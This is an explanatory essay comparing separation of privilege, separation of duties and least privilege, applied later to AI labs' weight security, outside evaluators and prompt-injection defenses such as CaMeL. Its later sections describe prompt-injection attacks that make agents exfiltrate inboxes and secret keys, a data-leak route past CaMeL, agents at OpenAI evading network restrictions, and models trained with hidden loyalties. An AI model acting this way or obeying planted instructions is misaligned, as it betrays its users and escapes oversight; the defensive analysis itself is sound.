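In the *Design Principles* chapter of his textbook, Bishop defines separation of privilege as the rule that a system "should not grant permission based on a single condition". He then writes that it is equivalent to separation of duty. His first example is a company whose checks for more than $75,000 need the signatures of two officers. This example fits both rules because it requires two signatures from two people, and it is also dual control.

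His other example comes from Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system, in which the root account can read, change or delete any file. A user can switch to root only if she knows the root password and belongs to a group called wheel. Requiring both conditions satisfies Bishop's definition. But one administrator can easily meet both, switch to root and delete the payroll without anybody's help, which separation of duties is supposed to prevent. The example therefore refutes the equivalence that Bishop states a few lines earlier.

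The wheel rule is not a strong two-key rule either. It stops a stranger who finds the root password but controls only an ordinary account. But a thief who takes over a wheel member's account could meet both conditions with that one break-in, because the account already has the membership and a malicious program running there could record the root password the next time the member types it.

Bishop's definition requires more than one condition to be met, regardless of who meets them, which is the broadest reading of the 1975 paragraph. Separation of duties requires more than one person. He treats least privilege as distinct from both. Under least privilege, a mail server should be able to write a message into the delivery directory but should lose access to the file once it has finished. He points out that root breaks this rule, because anyone who uses it to make backups can also delete files.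 The wheel group restricts who can become root but does not limit what root can do afterwards.

Microsoft's article on database security has a similar example. To create a table in SQL Server, a user needs one permission on the database and another on the schema, the part of the database that will hold the table. One account can have both, so one stolen password may be enough to create a table. The article also describes a summary of sales that draws on a detailed table of orders. If the summary and the table have different owners, a user needs permission on both to read the summary. But the article notes that permission on the table alone is enough to read the detailed orders.

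Microsoft's author, unlike Bishop, doesn't count two devices held by one person as separation of duties. But he gives "privilege separation" as another name for separation of privilege, and then has to explain that OpenSSH's option of that name really applies least privilege.

### One principle under three official names

In its catalogue of security controls, NIST calls the principle "predicate permission". It says designers should consider requiring several authorized entities, which could be people or programs, to consent before a highly critical operation or access to highly sensitive data. NIST notes that Saltzer and Schroeder originally called this separation of privilege, and says it is "also equivalent to separation of duty".

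NIST changed the requirement as well as the name. The 1975 principle requires two keys, regardless of who holds them, while NIST requires several parties to consent, so one person with a password and a phone would no longer qualify. That brings the principle closer to separation of duties than Bishop's definition does. NIST gives two ways to implement it. Two officials can act together, as when both must order the firing of a nuclear weapon within a short time. Alternatively, the operation can be a sequence in which each action enables the next and no individual can enable more than one, much like Sandhu's electronic voucher.

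But the catalogue's own entry on separation of duties requires only that an organization document which duties it needs to separate and set people's access to match. For example, the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. If one employee grants permissions and another keeps the logs, the first can give a friend access to the payroll without asking anybody, and the second can only discover it later. Their duties are separate, but granting access doesn't need the consent of two parties. So predicate permission and separation of duties are not equivalent even as NIST describes them.

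The catalogue's cross-references add to the confusion. The entry for predicate permission lists only one related control, separation of duties. It omits dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a command, although that is the closest match in the catalogue. An engineer who follows the reference could end up with a control that still lets one person act alone.

Least privilege has its own entries, one for users' access and one for system design. NIST illustrates the design principle with an audit system that has separate interfaces for the manager who configures it, the operator who stores its data and the reviewer who only reads the data. This resembles separation of duties, but duties are separated only if a different person does each job. If one employee has an account for each interface, she can do all three jobs alone, even though least privilege still limits what she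 can do through each interface.

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) renames the principle again, as "distributed privilege", and a footnote repeats that it is equivalent to separation of duty. The guide keeps the simultaneous and sequenced forms, but its description of a sequence omits the condition that no individual may enable more than one action. Without that condition, one officer could take the first and third steps of a four-step sequence and another the second and fourth.

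The guide also adds a parallel form, in which several entities work at the same time and the outcome depends on their agreement or a vote. In the CERIAS post, Pascal Meunier, a security researcher at Purdue, calls majority voting "related, but not identical" to separation of privilege, which in his view requires every party to agree. A two-out-of-three vote does meet the two-key definition, but it weakens the guide's claim that an attacker has to target everyone who shares the privilege, because targeting two of the three is enough.

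Elsewhere in the same guide, an entry on "domain separation" describes systems that keep administrators' functions and data apart from those of ordinary users, and calls this the separation of "roles or privileges". Such systems don't require one person to consent to another's action. The term has much the same meaning in OpenSSH.

### Splitting one program in two

OpenSSH lets people log in to distant computers. Its server needs root's powers throughout a connection, for example to use its private key. A programming error in the code that reads strangers' messages could therefore have given root's powers to an attacker who hadn't even logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the server to contain such errors:

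1. When a connection arrives, the server starts a process with full privileges, called the monitor.
2. The monitor starts a child process, which gives up its privileges. The child takes on an otherwise unused identity and can see only an empty directory. It handles all communication with the stranger.
3. To prove the server's identity, the child needs a signature made with the private key. It asks the monitor, which returns the signature and keeps the key to itself.
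4. The stranger tries to log in. In one method, the child asks the monitor for a challenge, passes it to the stranger and brings back the answer. The monitor remembers the challenge it issued and checks the answer.
5. If the login succeeds, the child hands its unfinished work to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child with that user's privileges and no others.
6. When the user needs something that only root can provide, such as a new terminal, the child asks for it. The monitor opens the terminal and passes it over.

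The monitor checks every request against a list of those permitted at that stage, and shuts down if the child sends any other. An attacker who takes over the first child therefore gets a process with no files and no special powers. Ideally, he can harm only himself, by breaking his own connection, although Provos and colleagues accept that he might still use up the computer's resources.

"Preventing Privilege Escalation" (2003) reports that splitting OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged parts would have contained security holes in earlier versions, including some that nobody knew about when the split was built, with no noticeable loss of speed. The split also reduces the amount of privileged code that auditors need to read closely. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory, and designers of AI agents have since divided their systems along similar lines.

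Provos and colleagues give least privilege as the motivation for their work and never claim to have added a second key. Meunier complains that the name "privilege separation" suggests they did. By his definition, OpenSSH has no separation of privilege, because it divides its code into compartments and applies least privilege to each one.

In OpenSSH, the child requests a signature and the monitor checks the request, but the monitor can also sign without being asked. An attacker who takes over the monitor can therefore sign without the child. Meunier is right about this. In Saltzer and Schroeder's grade record, by contrast, the assistant and the grade program each lack something that the other has. For a signature to require two processes, the programmers would have to divide the private key between them so that neither could sign alone.

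In January 2008, a reader commented on the post that he says "dual-control" instead of "privilege separation", whether or not the control is really dual. He thought laypeople would understand it. Anyone who works with payment cards would take "dual-control" to mean that two people are required.

### One name for two weaknesses

The nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software and hardware flaws. Two of its entries give "Separation of Privilege" as an alternative name, even though the phrase describes a remedy and the entries describe flaws.

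MITRE's *CWE-653* covers products that fail to isolate parts needing different privileges. In some versions of Unix, for example, an account called bin owns the system's programs, and root runs them. An attacker who takes over bin can alter a program and gain root's powers when root next runs it. MITRE's *CWE-654* covers decisions that depend largely on one condition, or on the integrity of one object or entity. Its simplest example is a login that asks only for a password.

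A system can have one flaw without the other. OpenSSH with password login has good compartments, but anyone who learns a user's password can log in as that user. A program that requires both a password and a phone code uses two factors, but has no compartments if it runs entirely as root. MITRE argues that proper compartments implicitly add factors to a decision. This is partly true, since an attacker who controls OpenSSH's child process still has to get a request past the monitor. MITRE also notes that a decision can involve several factors without compartments. For example, a single undivided program can make every required check on a digital certificate.

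MITRE now discourages the term "separation of privilege" in both entries because people interpret it in several ways. It acknowledges that using the term for poor compartmentalization conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, which matches the flaw of relying on a single factor. It also describes compartmentalization as one way to reduce privileges, which supports Meunier's view that OpenSSH's split is least privilege.

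Dropping the name leaves open whether two conditions are enough when one person meets both. Bishop's wheel rule meets the part of MITRE's single-factor entry about conditions, because it has two. It arguably fails the part about relying on one entity, because everything depends on one administrator. The entry's suggested fix is to make several checks at once or, failing that, one after another, and neither version requires different people.

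### What the textbooks kept

Before his 2012 article on the 1975 principles, Smith reviewed twelve information security textbooks from the previous ten years while looking for one to use in an introductory course. Almost all of them recognized least privilege and usually called it a principle, but some authors treated separation of privilege as a control. It also appeared under many names, "sometimes morphing into 'segregation of duties'". A US government committee used that name for it too, in its training standards.

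Smith adds that authors often define these variants identically and illustrate them with the same examples. That is evidence that people use the names interchangeably, though he gives no count and chose the books for teaching, not as a sample of the field. It isn't good evidence that the rules are the same, because the examples authors keep reusing, the check that needs two signatures and the missile launch that needs two officers, are cases in which separation of privilege and separation of duties lead to the same result.

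Saltzer published a textbook with Frans Kaashoek in 2009, *Principles of Computer System Design*. Smith writes that the book essentially inherited six of the eight 1975 principles, including least privilege, and restated a seventh, psychological acceptability, as "least astonishment". Separation of privilege is the only one without a successor in his account, and he doesn't explain the omission.

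Smith nevertheless counts separation of privilege as one of five principles that "still thrive". This makes sense if he means that the idea survives under other names. His textbook includes "separation of duty", which divides a critical task among separate individuals or entities, and "defense in depth", which makes an attacker defeat several independent layers. Roughly, the requirement for several people became part of separation of duty, and the requirement for several conditions became part of defense in depth.

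### When the two rules coincide

The equivalence that Bishop and NIST assert has a reasonable defense. A protected act can be treated as a complete task, and each key it needs as one of the permissions for that task. If the act needs *n* keys, where *n* is at least 2, and a different person holds each one, nobody can finish the task alone, so the arrangement passes the formal test for separation of duties. It passes even at the strictest setting, *k* = *n*, because any *n* − 1 of the holders are still one key short.

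Conversely, if the act is possible but no single person can perform it, it must need at least two keys, because whoever held a single sufficient key could act alone. Under these conditions, which the $75,000 check meets, the two rules forbid exactly the same arrangements.

Separation of privilege does not ensure separation of duties, because one person may hold every key. An administrator who belongs to the wheel group and knows the root password satisfies separation of privilege but violates separation of duties. So does a database user with both of the permissions needed to create a table. A company required to separate its administrators' duties might give each administrator a phone code in addition to a password. An auditor who thought the two terms were equivalent might accept this, even though each administrator could still steal alone.

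When one officer and a matching program must both approve the steel payment, the payment needs two keys but only one person. Whether duties are separate then depends on whether a program counts as a party. NIST's and Smith's references to "entities" seem to allow it, but an accountant who wants a second person to see each payment would not count the program.

The equivalence also fails when a task consists of several acts. A company can divide a purchase among three employees and still let one of them send the $80,000 payment with a single password. This arrangement passes the formal test for separation of duties, even though the payment lacks separation of privilege.

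Finally, the keys have to stay with different people. A manager with two accounts, or an employee who changes jobs halfway through a purchase, breaks that condition.

### Who uses which term for what

| Source | Term | What it covers | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltzer and Schroeder | Separation of privilege | An act that needs two keys | Separation of privilege |
| Bishop | Separation of privilege, "equivalent" to separation of duty | More than one condition, which one person may meet | Separation of privilege |
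| Provos and colleagues | Privilege separation | A program split into privileged and unprivileged parts | Least privilege |
| CERIAS | Separation of privilege | One privilege divided among parties who must all agree | Separation of privilege |
| MITRE, CWE-653 | Separation of privilege (discouraged) | Failure to isolate parts with different privileges | Least privilege |
| MITRE, CWE-654 | Separation of privilege (discouraged) | Reliance on a single factor | Separation of privilege |
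| Smith's textbook | Separation of duty | A critical task divided among individuals or entities | Separation of duties |
| Microsoft | Separation of privilege, or privilege separation | Several controls or permissions, which one person may hold | Separation of privilege |
| NIST's catalogue | Predicate permission | Consent of several entities to a critical operation | Separation of privilege |
| NIST's catalogue | Dual authorization, or two-person control | Two people's approval of one command | Dual control |
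| NIST's engineering guide | Distributed privilege | Coordinated action by several entities, including votes | Separation of privilege |

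## 2024 to 2026: controls on the people who hold AI models

AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, apply several of these controls to their own staff. Much of the effort goes into guarding a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, without the laboratory's filters and monitoring. Unlike Citigroup's $81 trillion entry, such a theft can't be reversed.

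### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the RAND Corporation published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, a laboratory at level 1 can hold off only amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 is for a laboratory that a nation state has made a priority target.

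*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which previewed the report, describes a laboratory at level 5. Its staff can reach the weights only from a secure room like those governments use for classified material. The laboratory keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, vets every hardware component that handles them, and regularly has testers try to steal them. These four measures make the weights harder to reach, but none is a two-key rule, so an authorized employee inside the room might still be able to copy them alone.

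A RAND newsletter listed steps that laboratories could take immediately, including letting fewer people reach the weights, which is least privilege. As an invented example, suppose each account with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 such accounts, the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 5 percent, and with 50 accounts it is about 0.5 percent. If the laboratory keeps all 500 but requires any two to act together, the chance that the thief gets enough accounts is about 0.12 percent. Like the 2-of-10 rule, this two-person rule is weaker because many pairs of employees can satisfy it, in this case nearly 125,000.

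Later work builds on the levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision, sets requirements for data centers that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

Dual control can protect a file by requiring two people to open it, but it doesn't work well for know-how, because one employee can give away a training method in a short conversation without opening anything. A laboratory can instead tell fewer people about the method, which is least privilege, or arrange that nobody knows all of it, which is split knowledge.

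### Two-party access at Anthropic

Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included more than 100 new security controls. One of them, which Anthropic calls two-party control, works like this:

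1. An employee who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second party authorizes it at the time.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

The first and third steps together are dual control, assuming that the second party is a person, as Anthropic's phrase "peer review" implies. The expiry date applies least privilege to time. The second party also hears a reason and can refuse, which is some four-eyes review, but only of the request and not of the work that follows. Once the employee has permission, they can work alone until it expires. The Air Force's two-man policy was stricter because both people had to stay as long as the weapon was out of storage.

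Anthropic claims only that the rule makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights, not that it would stop a determined employee. The ASL-3 security standard puts "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, and a footnote defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. That definition covers the people who go through the two-party procedure, so the standard doesn't promise to stop them.

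The same set of protections includes measures of quite different kinds.

| Measure | How it works | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | A second party authorizes each request for access | Dual control |
| Role-based access | Employees get only the access their role needs | Least privilege |
| Expiring permission | Access ends without anybody having to remove it | Least privilege |
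| Extra code review | Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews | Four-eyes review |
| Approved-software lists | Company devices run only listed programs | None of the five |
| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data can leave | None of the five |

The limits on outgoing data work because the weights are so large. If a model took up a terabyte and the network let out only 5 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to remove it, and the security staff could notice the unusual traffic and cut it off. These numbers are also invented, since Anthropic published none. Like the clerk's daily cap on payments, the limit holds even against two employees who conspire, unless one of them can raise it. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

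Almost all of this information comes from Anthropic itself. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and Anthropic also has several security certifications that require audits. But it did not name the auditors or publish their findings, and a design review can't show that staff follow the procedure every day. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. If any of those applied to the two-party rule, they allowed access with only one person's approval. Anthropic rewrote its wider safety policy in February 2026, so the details may have changed.

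### Other laboratories and outside graders

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that many people end up with access to a large model's weights, because gathering data and training the model takes many teams. The company applies least privilege, backed by monitoring: a dedicated team continuously watches who has access and how they use it, and looks for access it can remove. Staff also log in with a security key as an additional factor. This satisfies the broad reading of separation of privilege, but one employee holds both factors.

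*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, describes a laboratory that requires several parties to agree before anyone reaches "especially sensitive assets". Its defenses are also not designed to resist sophisticated insiders. The description is so close to Anthropic's that it may rest on the same public documents, in which case it isn't independent evidence. It does add that the laboratory sometimes gives the AI model itself access to fairly sensitive internal resources, so the model needs limits as well as the employees.

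Outsiders have mostly been able to check only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published policies. One company had pledged to follow RAND's recommendations and make theft of its weights "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers, and eventually for states. The paper gave the company zero on whether it had set measurable thresholds for containing its models. The company also promised strong access controls but didn't state how many people would have access or how many would have to approve that access, so an outsider can't tell whether it means least privilege, dual control or both.

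### Staged access

A laboratory that keeps a model's weights to itself can also decide who may use the model. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to a group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organizations. In 2025 the company had described a smaller version of this, in which organizations could get exemptions from some of the filters on Claude if Anthropic found that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. Anthropic monitored the exempted organizations and could turn the filters back on.

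Staged access applies least privilege to customers. An admitted bank can use the model without anyone else's approval, and a thief inside the bank's network may be able to do the same. Staged access also does not restrain the laboratory, which alone decides which customers to admit.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for 90 days, and the final arrangement is voluntary. Officials can warn a company if they find something alarming, but the company does not need their consent to release the model.

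Shortening the list has a drawback that doesn't arise with the steel company's payments. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group might use AI that surpasses top human experts to seize control of a state. Least privilege would limit a dangerous capability to as few people as possible, but they strongly recommend against leaving it with only one actor. They want laboratories to share such capabilities with auditors, government safety institutes and officials from different branches of government, so that nobody gains an overwhelming advantage.

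If a laboratory and a government agency can each use a hacking model alone, the arrangement is 1-of-2, not a two-key rule. Sharing access protects against monopoly by giving other people the same power, as when two rival countries have the same weapon. Davidson and colleagues accept that terrorists or foreign adversaries could benefit from wide sharing. For hacking capabilities, they suggest starting with the people who secure critical systems and having several parties monitor what those people do. They would also separate duties inside a laboratory by excluding executives and the staff who do the last stages of training from this defensive work, because those people are well placed to tamper with the next model.

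### Evaluators who can look but not stop

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call this a good step but point out that such evaluators can only ask, warn or publish. As far as they could tell in October, no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

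An embedded evaluator is therefore like a manager who can read every payment but cannot reject any, and the number of approvals needed to train or release a model stays the same. The evaluator can still make a difference, because someone working on site may find a problem before a release, and a company will hesitate to ignore a warning that may become public.

Amodei had cited bank supervision as his model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three things the plan lacks. The bank doesn't pay its supervisor, everyone knows the steps that turn a question into an order, and the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund that an independent body would run. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. At the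 end of this path, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop a short list of acts, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment.

A supervisor's power to stop a training run is similar to a second key, but the run goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas a Titan missile stayed in its silo if either officer did nothing. Ordinary work can therefore continue when the supervisor is ill, but the power to stop doesn't help if the supervisor notices a problem too late.

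The supervisor's stop differs from the rocket launch check to which the paper compares it. Before a launch, controllers ask each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, so the launch needs every station's consent. The supervisor's stop comes at the end of a process that begins only when somebody raises a concern.

Another part of the proposal comes closer to requiring the supervisor's consent. Each laboratory would publish in advance which evaluations and reviews it must finish before its next major step, and the supervisor would verify that it had. If the step could not begin without that verification, the supervisor would hold a second key. But the proposal allows overrides if the supervisor publishes them, so the laboratory might still go ahead alone.

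They also want a record of every consequential decision that names who made it. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome would challenge the decision beforehand, and the record would show whether the decision maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. This is four-eyes review in which the reviewer can't block a decision, but can make overriding the challenge embarrassing later.

Events in 2026 suggest how late a supervisor might be to recognize a problem. Between May and July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An evaluator with the same access and the power to order a stop might have been just as slow. Switzerland's financial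 regulator failed in a different way. It had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't show that their measures would work. The comparison with banks reasonably supports having a supervisor with real powers, but a bank's capital is much easier to measure than what an AI model might do.

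### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments that the president characterized as "self-policing". The accord has four layers, whose text The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

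| Layer | What it does | Can it stop a training run or a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behavior, and keep them from hacking other systems | The wording covers what models do, not who may approve a release |
| Internal team | Tests whether the controls work and sees that somebody fixes any problems | Not stated |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assesses whether the controls work | No, it assesses and reports |
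| Independent board committee | Receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | Not stated, though a board may have such powers anyway |

The layers separate running the controls from testing them, which is a form of separation of duties. If the company really does use different people, no one can both run the monitoring and certify to the board that it is sound. But none of the layers requires a second party's consent for a training run or a release, so a chief executive who could order a release alone before the accord still can.

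The board committee has the best chance of becoming a second key holder. A board can usually overrule or dismiss a chief executive, and a company could require the committee's vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. The accord doesn't include such a rule. Even with one, the committee might not be independent enough to use its power if a founder controls most of the votes for directors.

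The external auditor has less power than that, and the company chooses who it is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge independence by who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays. An auditor that the company hires does badly on both counts, though one with a reputation to protect will not approve just anything.

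The companies were still setting up these arrangements in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Auditors can't learn much about how well the controls work until those standards exist.

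### Keeping one leader from directing a company's AI alone

Davidson and colleagues worry most about a chief executive or head of state who misuses AI himself, and an accord among chief executives does little about that danger. They fear that a company leader could have a model trained to serve him secretly, then use it to build others with the same hidden loyalty, some of which armies might end up using. They treat senior executives as the most significant insider threat, because executives may already have the permissions they need or may demand them.

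Their remedies include nearly every control that the steel company could have used.

| Proposal | Closest control | Can the second party stop the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must permit any use of a model without its safety training | Dual control | Yes, if executives can't overrule them |
| Different teams write a model's rules, prepare its training data and train it | Separation of duties | Only if work can't proceed without each team |
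| Several people review all code used in development | Four-eyes review | Yes, if the software blocks unreviewed code |
| Staff compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places | A check after the event | No, but it exposes later tampering |
| An independent board has authority over the company's decisions | Depends on the board's powers | Only if decisions need its approval |
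| Contracts let a government veto dangerous projects | Separation of privilege | Yes, for projects that the contract covers |

Splitting the training work among teams is meant to limit what any one employee can do. Someone who only prepares the data would find it much harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model than someone who controls every stage. As with the divided purchase, though, an honest team may carry out a dishonest instruction without recognizing it. The paper also notes that two people could conspire, with one writing harmful code and the other approving it.

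A chief executive is harder to guard against than a bribed clerk because he can order both key holders to approve a request, dismiss one who refuses, or appoint friendlier people. Every key holder inside the company depends on him, so they can all fail together, however many there are. The problem gets worse if AI systems replace most employees, because fewer people are left who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues would therefore keep different human teams in control of different stages of development even after AI can do all the work, and would have employees keep some influence over the company's decisions.

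Some of these rules would hinder even loyal staff. Researchers routinely retrain models in small ways for their experiments, and Davidson and colleagues say that any such change might remove a model's safeguards. Requiring a second person for each experiment would slow the laboratory down, but exempting experiments would let insiders get around the rule for finished models. Davidson and colleagues suggest logging these changes and testing the models automatically afterwards, but they call for more research and don't claim to have solved the problem.

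They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections on the way to seizing power. The least vulnerable protections are those the leader cannot remove alone, such as government oversight and software-enforced terms of service. That is the best argument for putting one key outside the company. A contract that gives both the company and the government a veto resembles the safe-deposit box, whose two key holders have different interests and employers.

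The comparison holds only while the interests differ. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely plotters, and a president and a chief executive who both wanted more power could turn their keys together. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want information about models to reach the legislature, including members of all the major parties, and want governments to buy military AI from several companies. They would also bar any single person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Their argument, published in April 2025, is about AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and nobody can yet test these protections in the situation they were designed for.

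## 2025 to 2026: permission limits on AI agents

AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, now hold permissions inside companies alongside employees. They can read email, run commands and send payments, usually through the account of the person they work for. A company can apply the same controls to an agent as to a clerk, but an agent may also follow instructions that a stranger has written in a document it reads.

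### Instructions hidden in data

A prompt injection attack uses text to make a language model follow instructions its user never intended. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the attack direct when the user supplies the instructions, and indirect when an attacker plants them in a web page, email or document that the model processes during a task.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates indirect prompt injection with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which summarizes its user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email tells the bot to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The bot can do this without a stolen password or any extra permission, because it already has permission to read the inbox and send mail as part of its job.

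The attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the email as a single stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. Computer processors solved a similar problem long ago by letting the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that a stranger's data can't run as a program. Language models have no equivalent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures, based on repeated failures, that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model itself to separate instructions from data.

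In one of the paper's real cases, an attacker hid a prompt in a code file that told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from the developer's computer. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly let `ping` run without it. `ping` checks whether another computer responds, and it first sends a lookup across the internet to find that computer. The agent put the secrets into the lookup.

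Least privilege is hard to apply to AI agents because an agent's job changes with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them.

### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built on this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a user who wants to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

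1. The planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the channel's messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools. It fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns an email address.
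4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the messages or the address.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that somebody wrote in advance. The policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the channel can reach only the reading model, which can't act on it. But the attacker may still get that model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To prevent this, the policy can allow direct messages only to trusted recipients, in which case the interpreter blocks the message. It would also block a message to Bob's real address, because that address would come from the same untrusted channel.

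In CaMeL, "capabilities" are labels attached to data, and the policy reads them. The word had a different meaning in the 1975 paper, where a capability was a ticket that a program presented to prove its right to use something.

### How well CaMeL works

The usual test is AgentDojo, which *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes as 97 realistic tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, each of which faces nine attacks. They repeated every combination three times, with and without the policies, but some of the attacked runs didn't finish. The attack counts below total their results for the runs that did.

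| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Tasks solved with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks without policies | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks with policies | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

Dividing the agent into two models stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan never uses. If the user asked only for a summary of recent payments, for example, the plan contains no step that sends money. Adding the policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but the agent then failed almost half of the tasks it had solved without them. The benchmark's attacks were prepared in advance, so the result is only weak evidence of how well CaMeL would resist an attacker who studies it first.

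In two of the successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model fixed the program in advance, as CaMeL requires, but gave it a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools the agent used.

Garby and colleagues also found ways to leak a secret despite CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a public variable called *rich* to true, then resets it to false unless the account balance is high. If the balance is high, the reset never runs, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. A later line can then email an outsider whenever *rich* is true, which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent system in a language whose rules a computer has checked against such leaks.

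Combining several agents creates another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model processed the instruction as part of a trusted request and emailed the data, even though each agent had followed its own rules. The payments officer makes much the same mistake when paying a false invoice that was properly entered.

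Their remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. The extra protection reduced the number of tasks completed, though the drop was smaller with the strongest models.

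CaMeL also takes more computing. *ToolFence*, a 2026 paper on a rival design, attributes substantial overhead to writing the program, regenerating it after errors and calling the second model. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), planning everything first works poorly for long jobs such as software engineering, because the agent has to look at results and change its approach.

### Is any part of CaMeL a second key?

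CaMeL is mainly an example of privilege separation, like OpenSSH, and it serves least privilege. The reading model has no tools because extracting an address doesn't need any. The planning model can request powerful actions, so CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from it.

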